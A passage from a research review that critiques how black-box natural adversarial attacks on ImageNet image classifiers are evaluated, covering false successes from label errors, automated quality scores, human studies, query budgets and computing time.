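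Attacking only photographs that the victim classifies correctly removes many of the wrong labels. Guo found that a ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the photographs and that 28% of those had a wrong label, which implies that only about 5% of the rest did. But this selection doesn't exclude photographs that contain a second object.

Song, Go and Jung ran their main tests on the ImageNet-compatible set, which has hand-checked labels. But their tests of reused instructions used photographs from the validation set that Guo studied, and some of the answers they count as errors in the reuse tests are probably correct.

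### Why a search for failures collects false ones

Guo's main finding concerns benchmarks that keep only the images classifiers get wrong. Of the validation photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

An attack applies the same kind of filter to edits, because it discards every edit that the victim classifies correctly. Let $\pi$ be the share of edits that destroy the original label, $c$ the share of those that change the victim's answer, and $f$ the share of all edits that change it. Guo's formula then gives the share of false successes:

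$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Suppose that 5% of edits destroy the label and that 90% of these change the victim's answer. The results depend on how often the other edits fool the victim:

| Photograph | Label-preserving edits that fool the victim | False successes | False successes after a check that catches 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 14% | 3% |
| Medium | 10% | 32% | 9% |
| Hard | 1% | 83% | 49% |

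These invented figures show why a small share of bad edits can matter so much. On the hard photograph, an attack with 100 independent attempts would appear to succeed about 85% of the time, even with the check, and nearly half of those successes would be false. The same problem arises with classifiers that are hard to fool. A low overall rate of bad edits is therefore weak evidence that the successful edits kept their labels.

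### What the automated scores measure

Researchers usually assess adversarial images with automated scores, none of which directly tests whether people would give the original label. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't identify a single picture in which, for example, an alligator has become a log. It also depends on the reference set. In the latent attack by Chen and colleagues, the best search method had an FID of 59.6 with 720 queries, compared with 64.8 for ACA and 65.4 for DiffAttack. The unaltered photographs scored 57.8 against the same reference statistics, so the increases were 1.8, 7.0 and 7.6, and the latent attack's advantage is much larger than the raw values suggest. Another of the latent searches scored 57.6, slightly better than the unaltered photographs, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

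LPIPS compares each edited image with its original, and a lower score means the two are more similar. Chen and colleagues report about 0.11 for their best search method, 0.143 for DiffAttack and 0.386 for ACA. With the strongest guidance towards the runner-up class, their own score rises to 0.164, above DiffAttack's. A low score makes it less likely that the object has changed completely, but a small edit could still hide the one feature that separates two dog breeds.

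Song, Go and Jung measure similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They compare the features that it extracts from the original and the edited image, and a higher score means more similar. They also use five quality scores that require no original, for which higher is again better. These scores come from models that predict how people would rate a picture's technical or aesthetic quality. The table gives ranges over three source classifiers for the first two measures:

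| Measure | Adversarial Scenario Attack | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 similarity | 0.78–0.80 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.63–0.76 |
| FID | 59.9–62.0 | 65.2–67.5 | 51.9–71.8 |
| NIMA-AVA | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.19 |
| HyperIQA | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.616 |
| MUSIQ-AVA | 4.08 | 4.34 | 4.16 |
| MUSIQ-KonIQ | 50.26 | 55.51 | 55.61 |
| TReS | 71.06 | 79.11 | 81.51 |

The Adversarial Scenario Attack stays closest to the originals by DINOv2 similarity. Its FID is lower than ACA's for all three source classifiers, but DiffAttack's is lower still for two of them. ACA scores higher than the Adversarial Scenario Attack on all five quality measures, and DiffAttack scores higher on four. Song, Go and Jung call their attack's quality competitive, which is fair, but the table gives no scores for the unedited photographs, so it doesn't show whether any of the attacks made them worse. The quality measures also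 don't check the label, so a sharp, well-composed picture of the wrong animal would score well.

The FID values of about 60 here are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Song, Go and Jung describe FID as a distance from the original images, but by that definition unedited photographs would score zero instead of 57.8.

### Why a new background lowers similarity

LPIPS and DINOv2 measure similarity over the whole picture. If an alligator fills a quarter of the frame, replacing the riverbank changes the other three quarters, and the measured similarity falls even if the alligator is untouched and the new scene is believable. An edit that distorts the alligator and leaves the riverbank alone could get the same score.

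By Chen and colleagues' figures, NatADiff's pictures had little in common with the originals but still looked fairly natural. NatADiff makes a new picture from noise, so comparing its result with a photograph from the test set means comparing two unrelated pictures of the same class. The LPIPS was 0.738, nearly twice ACA's. BRISQUE and NIQE check a single image for departures from the statistics of natural photographs, and lower scores are better. NatADiff scored 18.06 on BRISQUE, close to the 17.58 of the unaltered photographs, and 6.74 on NIQE, somewhat further from their 5.64.

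A high similarity score can also be misleading. In Song, Go and Jung's tests, Natural Color Fool scored 0.95 or 0.96 on DINOv2 similarity, far above their own attack, because recolouring leaves every object in place. But when Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate images from six attacks, Natural Color Fool's images received the lowest ratings.

### What people notice

Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people. Each person saw 50 original photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers screened for colour blindness, tested whether participants understood the task, and included six attention checks.

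Two of the six attacks are new here. cAdv recolours a photograph by giving misleading hints to a colourisation network. AdvPP draws images from a diffusion model that stays close to the original's meaning, and uses the classifier's loss to push them towards a wrong label. The table shows how much lower people rated the attacked images than the originals, and how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the attacked images as modified. The last two columns give the Fréchet distance (FID's formula applied to DINOv2 features) and the approximate number of attacked images, calculated from the success rates.

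| Attack | Drop in human rating | Flagged by GPT-4o | Fréchet distance | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 29% | 1,865 | 241 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 61% | 793 | 1,270 |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 1.98 | 89% | 1,329 | 421 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 89% | 696 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 90% | 548 | 914 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 95% | 147 | 2,735 |

No attack came close to the tolerance of 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues had set, so people could tell that the images had been altered. The victim classifier may have contributed to this, because it was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise and probably took larger changes to fool than an ordinary classifier would.

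The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on automated measures, but set size may explain much of the reversal. The distance depends on an estimate of how hundreds of features vary together, and it tends to be too high when there are few images. The two smallest sets have the largest distances. Repeating the calculation with 241 images from every attack would show how much of the disagreement remains.

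Measures that compare each image with its original avoid this problem, but they didn't do well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, and the best, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. For three of the attacks, its correlation was close to zero.

These ratings measure whether people notice editing, not whether the image keeps its label. Someone may suspect that the fog in a picture is artificial and still see an alligator, while a flawless picture of a log would pass as real even if it was supposed to show an alligator. Visible editing matters to an attacker who needs to avoid a moderator's attention. A tester can tolerate some signs of editing but not a wrong label.

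### A language model as judge

GPT-4o did best on the attacks that people also found obvious. It missed most of AdvPP's images, which were also the hardest for people to detect. It rated 96% of the original photographs as real, so its low detection rate on AdvPP doesn't come from calling everything modified or answering at random. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Guo tested whether language models can tell if an image's label is right, which matters more here. One annotator labelled a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing the official labels and found that 10% of the official labels were wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Two language models that accept images found only 4.0% wrong and missed most of the errors the annotator had identified.

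The Adversarial Scenario Attack's own check, which Song, Go and Jung call the verifier, uses Gemma, the same model that writes the editing instructions. The verifier receives the original and the edited image side by side, a description of the original, and the instruction. It judges three things:

1. whether the edited image is a plausible result of the instruction,
2. whether the main subject still matches the description, and
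3. whether the edit changed only what it was meant to change, such as the background or lighting.

These questions should catch crude failures, such as a missing alligator. But the same model does both jobs, so its blind spots can affect both. If Gemma can't detect that a certain texture makes an alligator look like a crocodile, it may propose that texture and then approve the result. The verifier is also given what the picture is supposed to show. A person who reads "alligator covered in pale mud" before looking at a grey shape on a riverbank is more likely to see an alligator than someone who has to name the shape unaided.

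The attack can also try again after every rejection until the budget runs out. Each new edit that changes the victim's answer is another chance for the verifier to approve a bad image, as in the last column of the invented example above. Song, Go and Jung don't report in the main paper how often people agree with the verifier's decisions or how often it rejects an edit.

### When an instruction names another class

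The language model's instructions must not name another class, but Song, Go and Jung found an explicit ImageNet class in 0.9% to 6.5% of them, which they call leakage. They don't count a prediction of the named class as a success. If an instruction puts the alligator beside a cliff, for example, a prediction of "cliff" doesn't count, but a prediction of "lynx" still can.

This rule is sensible because it removes the most obvious false successes, but it applies only to the words of the instruction, while the victim classifies the picture. The editor may add a cliff to a rocky coast, boats to a harbour or skis to a ski slope, even if the instruction mentions none of them. The original photograph may also contain a second object, which becomes the most prominent one when fog covers the first. The share of successes in which the victim correctly names something else in the picture may therefore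 be higher than the leakage rate of 0.9% to 6.5%.

The verifier is unlikely to fill this gap, because a new background is supposed to contain new things. A better check would list every ImageNet class visible in the edited image and not count the attack as a success if the victim's predicted class is on the list. Annotators made such lists for ordinary photographs when they created ReImageNet.

### Human studies of the label

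Few studies have asked people whether generated adversarial images keep their label, and those studies tend to be small or to ask an easier question.

To confirm that setting $\mu=0.2$, which keeps the influence of the wrong class low, preserved the class that people see, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly chosen NatADiff pictures made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Because untrained people often can't name ImageNet's finer categories, such as dog breeds, the researchers used only 148 easily recognised classes. That makes the answers more reliable, but it leaves out the classes for which a small change is most likely to alter the label. With only 60 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5% even if all of them had kept their label. Adding participants wouldn't change that, since they would judge the same pictures.

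In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators saw two images and voted on whether both showed the "same item". Their instructions told them to answer yes if the overall shapes roughly matched, even if the second image had extra accessories. An annotator following these instructions could therefore approve an image in which the classifier had correctly named an accessory. Seeing the original image first also makes a distorted object easier to recognise.

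The older studies have similar limits. Song, Kushman and colleagues reported 88.8% agreement for handwritten digits, which have only ten possible labels and no background. Zhao and colleagues' pilot study tested only whether digits looked handwritten, not which digit people saw. Zhu and colleagues' ratings measured how clearly a picture showed the intended animal, so a picture of a clear cat next to a clear dog could score highly.

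Song, Go and Jung report no human study in the main paper. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one of their studies costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the attention checks. A study of labels could use the same recruitment and attention checks with a different question. Participants would see only the edited image and choose every label that applies from a short list containing the true class, the victim model's prediction and a few similar classes. An edit would count as a success if most people chose the true class and few chose the victim model's prediction.

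The study should also include edits that failed to fool the classifier. If people chose the true class for 98% of the failed edits but only 80% of the successful ones, keeping only the successful edits would favor images that people no longer recognize as the true class. A single average over a random sample of all edits would hide this difference.

### A neutral edit for comparison

Song, Go and Jung report a DINOv2 similarity of 0.78 to 0.80, which combines the effect of the new scene with that of the editor. Resizing and regenerating a photograph probably lowers its similarity somewhat even without a new scene. An instruction to change nothing would help separate the two effects, and would also be a useful control for the margin score, but the main paper reports no such edit. If this neutral edit scored 0.98, nearly all of the loss would come from the instructions, whereas a score of 0.85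 would mean that the editor was altering the alligator whatever the instruction.

Chen and colleagues' tests come close to such a control for Stable Diffusion. When they capped the change to each latent value at 0.02, a fifth of the usual limit, the average FID over two victims was 57.7, almost the same as for unaltered photographs. Regenerating a photograph from a slightly noisy latent therefore seems to have little effect on FID. This result doesn't carry over to FLUX.2, which works differently and at a much higher resolution than the original photographs.

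Neutral edits would also be useful in a human study. If people struggled to recognise the alligator after a neutral edit, the problem would be the editor, and changing the instructions would not fix it.

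## How the approaches compare in success, queries and computing cost

Song, Go and Jung, and Chen and colleagues each found that their own attack succeeded more often than its rivals. But the attacks in these tests differed in their access to the victim classifier, their help from surrogate models and how freely they could change the image. Any of these differences can raise a success rate even if the search is no better.

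### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim model before sending the final image, how much of the victim's output the attacker sees, how closely the attacker's data resembles the victim's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They treat downloaded models as a separate factor. Their definition of an attack assumes a limit on how much the image can change, so a comparison of natural adversarial images must also set the same limit for every attack.

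The attacks in the two studies differ on most of these points:

| Attack | Queries before the final image | Help from other classifiers | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | up to 100, with scores | none | unrestricted |
| Chen and colleagues' latent search | 360 or more, with scores | none | limited only in the latent |
| AdvFlow | yes, with scores | none | norm-bounded |
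| CGAttack, MCGAttack, DifAttack | yes, with scores | surrogates, during training | norm-bounded |
| DiffAttack, ACA, APA | none | a surrogate's gradients | unrestricted |

Suya and colleagues give an example of how such differences can mislead. In its original evaluation, ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates, averaged 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first made images that fooled the surrogates and sent those to the victim, then ran Square Attack only on the photographs for which this had failed. The combination averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%. The original advantage had come from the surrogates and not from how ODS-RGF used them.

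They also recommend including attacks that need less information than the new attack. When they adapted Square Attack to a classifier that returns one label and its confidence, an attack that used only the label mostly did better.

### The test with 100 queries

Song, Go and Jung allowed each attack at most 100 queries per photograph. The table gives success rates in percent, followed by the average number of queries per success:

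| Victim | AdvFlow | DifAttack | CGAttack | MCGAttack | Adversarial Scenario Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.6 (18.3) | 46.7 (37.0) | 44.0 (18.1) | 82.6 (4.2) | 94.1 (9.1) |
| ConvNeXt | 5.8 (32.3) | 17.2 (46.4) | 22.2 (16.1) | 49.4 (30.0) | 87.2 (13.8) |
| Swin-B | 4.1 (24.0) | 23.9 (45.8) | 19.5 (26.1) | 23.8 (30.8) | 89.3 (12.8) |
| DeiT-B | 5.9 (27.5) | 25.4 (48.4) | 16.3 (35.3) | 26.6 (35.2) | 88.0 (11.7) |
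| ViM-S | 8.1 (29.9) | 26.5 (43.4) | 17.7 (19.1) | 32.1 (29.5) | 90.9 (11.2) |
| MambaVision-B | 3.4 (29.3) | 17.2 (52.0) | 13.4 (25.9) | 20.9 (34.7) | 77.9 (14.5) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained against noise | 17.5 (23.3) | 27.5 (36.8) | 31.1 (30.1) | 44.3 (24.2) | 95.9 (7.8) |
| Inception-v3, trained against noise | 22.6 (20.5) | 36.2 (30.5) | 51.8 (16.9) | 52.8 (22.1) | 97.7 (6.1) |

MCGAttack succeeds almost as often as the Adversarial Scenario Attack on ResNet-50, but its success rate falls from 82.6% on that model to 23.8% on Swin-B, probably because of the surrogates its generator learned from. Song, Go and Jung took the images MCGAttack made while querying Swin-B and tested them on other classifiers. The images fooled Inception-v3 42.2% of the time and ResNet-50 37.7% of the time, both more often than they fooled Swin-B. When MCGAttack queried ConvNeXt or ViM-S instead, the rate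 on Inception-v3 hardly changed. The generator had apparently learned changes that suit older convolutional networks, and 100 queries were too few to adapt them to a transformer.

The Adversarial Scenario Attack was also freer to change the images. The four attacks it was compared with come from research on norm-bounded attacks, and their images stayed much closer to the originals, with DINOv2 similarities of 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the Adversarial Scenario Attack. The main paper doesn't give the limit that Song, Go and Jung set on the size of the four attacks' changes. A looser limit would presumably have raised their success rates but made the noise more visible.

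The 100-query budget hurts some rival methods more than others. AdvFlow submits 20 images per step, so it gets only five steps. With 10,000 queries, Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 95.6% success with it on ResNet-50. The small budget explains less of CGAttack's weak performance, because CGAttack averaged only 77 to 210 queries in its original tests, although those tests used different photographs and possibly better-matched surrogates.

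The comparison omits two obvious competitors, Square Attack and GFCS. Square Attack needs no surrogate or training. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the random noise it starts from fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on about 35% of images with the first query, a higher success rate than AdvFlow achieved on any victim with 100 queries. GFCS needs a surrogate, but so do three of the rivals already included. Lord and colleagues had reported a 99.9% success rate and a median of four queries for it on ResNet-50, so it might beat the Adversarial Scenario Attack on that victim if small, unnatural changes are acceptable. On Swin-B or ViM-S, that would depend on finding a suitable surrogate.

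### Counting the failures

Like Zheng and colleagues' averages, those in the table leave out failed attacks. If every failure uses the full budget $B$, the total number of queries per success is

$$\bar q+B\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $\bar q$ the average for successes. With $B=100$:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 457 | 2,375 |
| DifAttack | 151 | 364 |
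| CGAttack | 145 | 438 |
| MCGAttack | 25 | 351 |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | 15 | 25 |

MCGAttack loses its lead on ResNet-50 when the count includes queries from failed attempts, because it uses 100 queries on each of the 17% of photographs where it fails. This count suits a tester who wants many misleading pictures from any photographs, but the success rate matters more to someone who has to get one particular photograph past a filter.

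### Transfer from one classifier to others

Song, Go and Jung also tested whether images made against one classifier fool others. The Adversarial Scenario Attack received only scores from the first classifier, called the source, while ACA and DiffAttack used its gradients. The published averages cover 11 classifiers, including the source itself, which inflates them. The table gives each published average, followed by the average over the ten other classifiers:

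| Source | Adversarial Scenario Attack | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 55.9%, 52.6% | 62.2%, 60.3% | 58.5%, 55.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 56.9%, 53.8% | 65.0%, 63.4% | 76.3%, 74.2% |
| ViM-S | 52.7%, 48.9% | 61.6%, 59.4% | 55.8%, 52.5% |

ACA transfers better than the Adversarial Scenario Attack from every source model. DiffAttack's lead over the Adversarial Scenario Attack is small except when the source is ConvNeXt, and DiffAttack loses in five of six cases on the two victim models trained against noise. Song, Go and Jung call their attack's transfer competitive, which is reasonable for a method that never computes a gradient.

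Querying the victim directly usually works better than transferring images from a surrogate, but a good surrogate can replace 100 queries. DiffAttack's images made against ConvNeXt fooled MambaVision-B 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the Adversarial Scenario Attack, which queried MambaVision-B itself. On Swin-B, the rates were 88.2% for DiffAttack and 89.3% for the Adversarial Scenario Attack. With ViM-S as the surrogate, DiffAttack's rates were only 52.7% on MambaVision-B and 57.1% on Swin-B, so the attacker has to know which surrogate to use.

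### Latent queries compared with transfer attacks

Chen and colleagues' latent search with ZOsignSGD reduced average accuracy across their eleven victim models to 21.3% with up to 360 queries per image, and to 12.1% with up to 720. The best transfer attack on the same models, a variant of APA called APA-GC, reduced it to 17.7%.

The latent search's lead over APA-GC at 720 queries varies by classifier. On Swin-B, APA-GC was slightly stronger, leaving 21.2% compared with 22.4% for the latent search. The gaps are largest on the two MLP-Mixers, where APA-GC left 17.4% and 19.5% and the latent search left about 4.5%. Without the Mixers, the averages are 17.5% for APA-GC and 13.8% for the latent search, so the lead shrinks from 5.6 points to less than 4.

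The 17.7% is also an average over surrogates, and Song, Go and Jung's results for DiffAttack suggest how much the choice of surrogate can matter. An attacker with several surrogates can use them all. Chen and colleagues made APA-GC images with eight or nine surrogates for each victim. An attacker with 720 queries could submit all of those images, using at most nine queries, and succeed if any one worked. The latent search could then be used on the photographs where they all failed, as Square Attack was in Suya and colleagues' example. Comparing the attacks this way would give both the same access to the victim. The transfer attack's figure would fall below 17.7% unless it failed on the same photographs with every surrogate.

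Suya and colleagues recommend testing on victims trained to resist attacks, because weak and strong attacks look alike on easy victims. Chen and colleagues included four such classifiers, all trained against norm-bounded noise:

| Attack | Queries | Average remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack | | 43.9% |
| ACA | | 35.4% |
| NatADiff | | 34.5% |
| APA-GC | | 16.5% |
| Latent search | 360 | 15.5% |
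| Latent search | 720 | 9.6% |
| Latent search with runner-up guidance | 725 | 5.5% |

These victims were no harder than ordinary ones for the latent search, which left the ordinary victims classifying 12.1% of images correctly after the same 720 queries. The Adversarial Scenario Attack had its two highest success rates on such classifiers. Training against faint noise evidently doesn't prepare a classifier for new textures or scenes, so these victims aren't the harder test that Suya and colleagues had in mind. ConvNeXt, Swin-B and MambaVision-B are closer to that test.

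### The two surrogate-free attacks side by side

Neither study tested the other's attack, and no independent test of the Adversarial Scenario Attack seems to have appeared yet. A rough comparison is still possible, because both studies used the ImageNet-compatible set and six of the same types of victim. If photographs that a victim misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, the success rate is

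$$1-\frac{\text{remaining accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The original accuracy is available for two of the six victims. For the others, the formula gives an upper limit, because the original accuracy can't exceed 100%:

| Victim | Adversarial Scenario Attack, up to 100 queries | Latent search, up to 720 | Latent search with runner-up guidance, up to 725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | at most 89.7% | at most 94.7% |
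| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | at most 77.6% | at most 88.0% |
| Swin-B | 89.3% | at most 77.6% | at most 89.1% |
| DeiT-B | 88.0% | at most 81.1% | at most 91.2% |
| Inception-v3, trained against noise | 97.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained against noise | 95.9% | 85.4% | 91.7% |

The Adversarial Scenario Attack beats the unguided latent search on all six with about a seventh of the query budget. The guided version comes close on the four ordinary victims. (The two studies may have used different versions of some classifiers, which could shift the rates by a few points.)

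But the latent search mostly changes textures and keeps the scene, while the Adversarial Scenario Attack can replace the whole background. Larger changes make it easier to fool the classifier, but also make it more likely that the original label no longer fits the image. The comparison therefore supports a claim about queries, but the ranking by success could change if people judged whether the images from both attacks still fit their original labels.

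### Computing time

Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about total effort and that researchers should report running time as well as queries. In their label-only tests on Inception-v3, an attack using Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often at small query budgets than RayS, a simpler attack. But RayS succeeded far more often when they compared the two by running time.

Song, Go and Jung measured time on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU. The last column combines training with the time for 1,000 photographs:

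| Attack | Training beforehand | Time per image | Total for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 652 s | 132 s | 37 hours |
| DifAttack | 4,939 s | 198 s | 56 hours |
| CGAttack | 15,646 s | 730 s | 207 hours |
| MCGAttack | 69,343 s | 1,052 s | 311 hours |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | none | 26 s | 7 hours |

Training is only a small part of these totals. MCGAttack's 69,343 seconds of training, about 19 hours, equal the time it takes to attack 66 photographs. Most of the Adversarial Scenario Attack's advantage therefore comes from its time per image, which is less certain than the training time. With a limit of 100 queries, MCGAttack's 1,052 seconds per image would mean more than 10 seconds per query, although a classifier needs only a fraction of a second. Updating MCGAttack's generator also takes time, but Song, Go and Jung don't say which victim or query budget they used for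 the timing. If they ran the rivals with larger budgets, the comparison would overstate the difference.

Chen and colleagues timed their attacks on two other GPUs, an L40 and the newer RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, with ResNet-50 as the victim or surrogate:

| Attack | L40 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search, up to 360 queries | 10.3 s | 6.5 s |
| Latent search, up to 720 queries | 12.2 s | 7.6 s |
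| With prompt search, up to 665 queries | 22.4 s | 13.9 s |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 s | 10.9 s |
| Latent-HSJA, 360 queries | 50.8 s | 33.6 s |
| APA-GC | 82.9 s | 46.6 s |
| NatADiff | 90.3 s | 41.4 s |
| ACA | 115.3 s | 63.2 s |

Doubling the query limit increases the time by less than a fifth, probably because many searches stop early and preparing each photograph takes the same time at either limit. Making APA-GC images with eight surrogates, as suggested above, would take about 11 minutes on the L40.

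The latent search takes less than half as long per photograph as the Adversarial Scenario Attack, even though the latter ran on the more powerful card, the B200. The latent search is faster because it can test a candidate by decoding a latent, whereas the Adversarial Scenario Attack has to run a large image editor for every query and a language model in every round. But these times are for classifiers running on the researchers' own hardware. If a service accepted one query per second, the latent search's 720 queries would take 12 minutes and the Adversarial Scenario Attack's 100 would take less than two. At the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, they would cost $1.73 and $0.24. The latent search is therefore better suited to a tester with a local copy of the classifier, and the Adversarial Scenario Attack to one who pays for every query.

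### Whether a downloaded model counts as preparation

Song, Go and Jung list zero training time for the FLUX.2 editor because Black Forest Labs had already trained it, but 652 seconds for AdvFlow's flow because they trained it themselves. Both are image generators whose training involved no victim classifier and no attack. If someone published a ready-made flow, AdvFlow's preparation time would also fall to zero, and the attack would work exactly as before.

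When an attacker downloads a surrogate, Suya and colleagues count the attacker's own data as zero and classify the attack by how closely the surrogate's training data resembles the victim's. By the same rule, the Adversarial Scenario Attack uses none of the attacker's own data but a great deal of other people's. So does DiffAttack, which combines Stable Diffusion with a downloaded classifier and also needs no training before the attack. The advantage of the Adversarial Scenario Attack over DiffAttack is that it works without a surrogate.

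There is a good case for leaving the editor's training out of the attacker's computing total. An attacker choosing a method today has no reason to count computation that others have already done, and the editor's developers would have trained it anyway. Anyone can download the editor, and it doesn't have to resemble the victim model. MCGAttack's results on Swin-B show the risk of using a prior that depends on such a resemblance.

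The 100-query test compares combinations of a generator and a search, so it doesn't show which search is better. Song, Go and Jung acknowledge that the editor limits the quality of their images and that a better one may improve them. The editor may also affect the success rate, and AdvFlow's flow is a far weaker generator than FLUX.2. To compare the searches alone, each would need the same editor. For example, a genetic algorithm with fixed word lists and the language model could both write instructions for FLUX.2. The published results don't include such a test.

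### Commercial services

Both studies used research classifiers that return a confidence for every class. Attacks on commercial services go back further, but most have used small pixel changes. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, tested it on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels arbitrary pictures. An attack counted as successful if it removed the original picture's three highest-ranked labels. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had succeeded on 70% of 50 photographs, compared with 25% for an earlier attack. Feng and colleagues used the same criterion when they tested CGAttack on Imagga.

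That criterion would not work for the Adversarial Scenario Attack. If the top labels for the alligator photograph are "alligator", "river" and "grass", and an edit replaces the riverbank with a concrete ramp, the service should drop "river" and "grass". A fair test would count only the loss of the object's own label, and would accept a more general label such as "reptile" as correct.

The margin score would also need to change, because it assumes that the classes exclude one another, so that a rise in one wrong class is a step towards a mistake. A tagging service can correctly give both "alligator" and "reptile" high confidence. The attacker could instead try to lower the confidence in every label that correctly names the animal. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the number varied between queries. Those scores would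 be enough for this purpose, since a label that drops off the list has become less likely. Nobody appears to have tested whether 100 queries would be enough on such a service.
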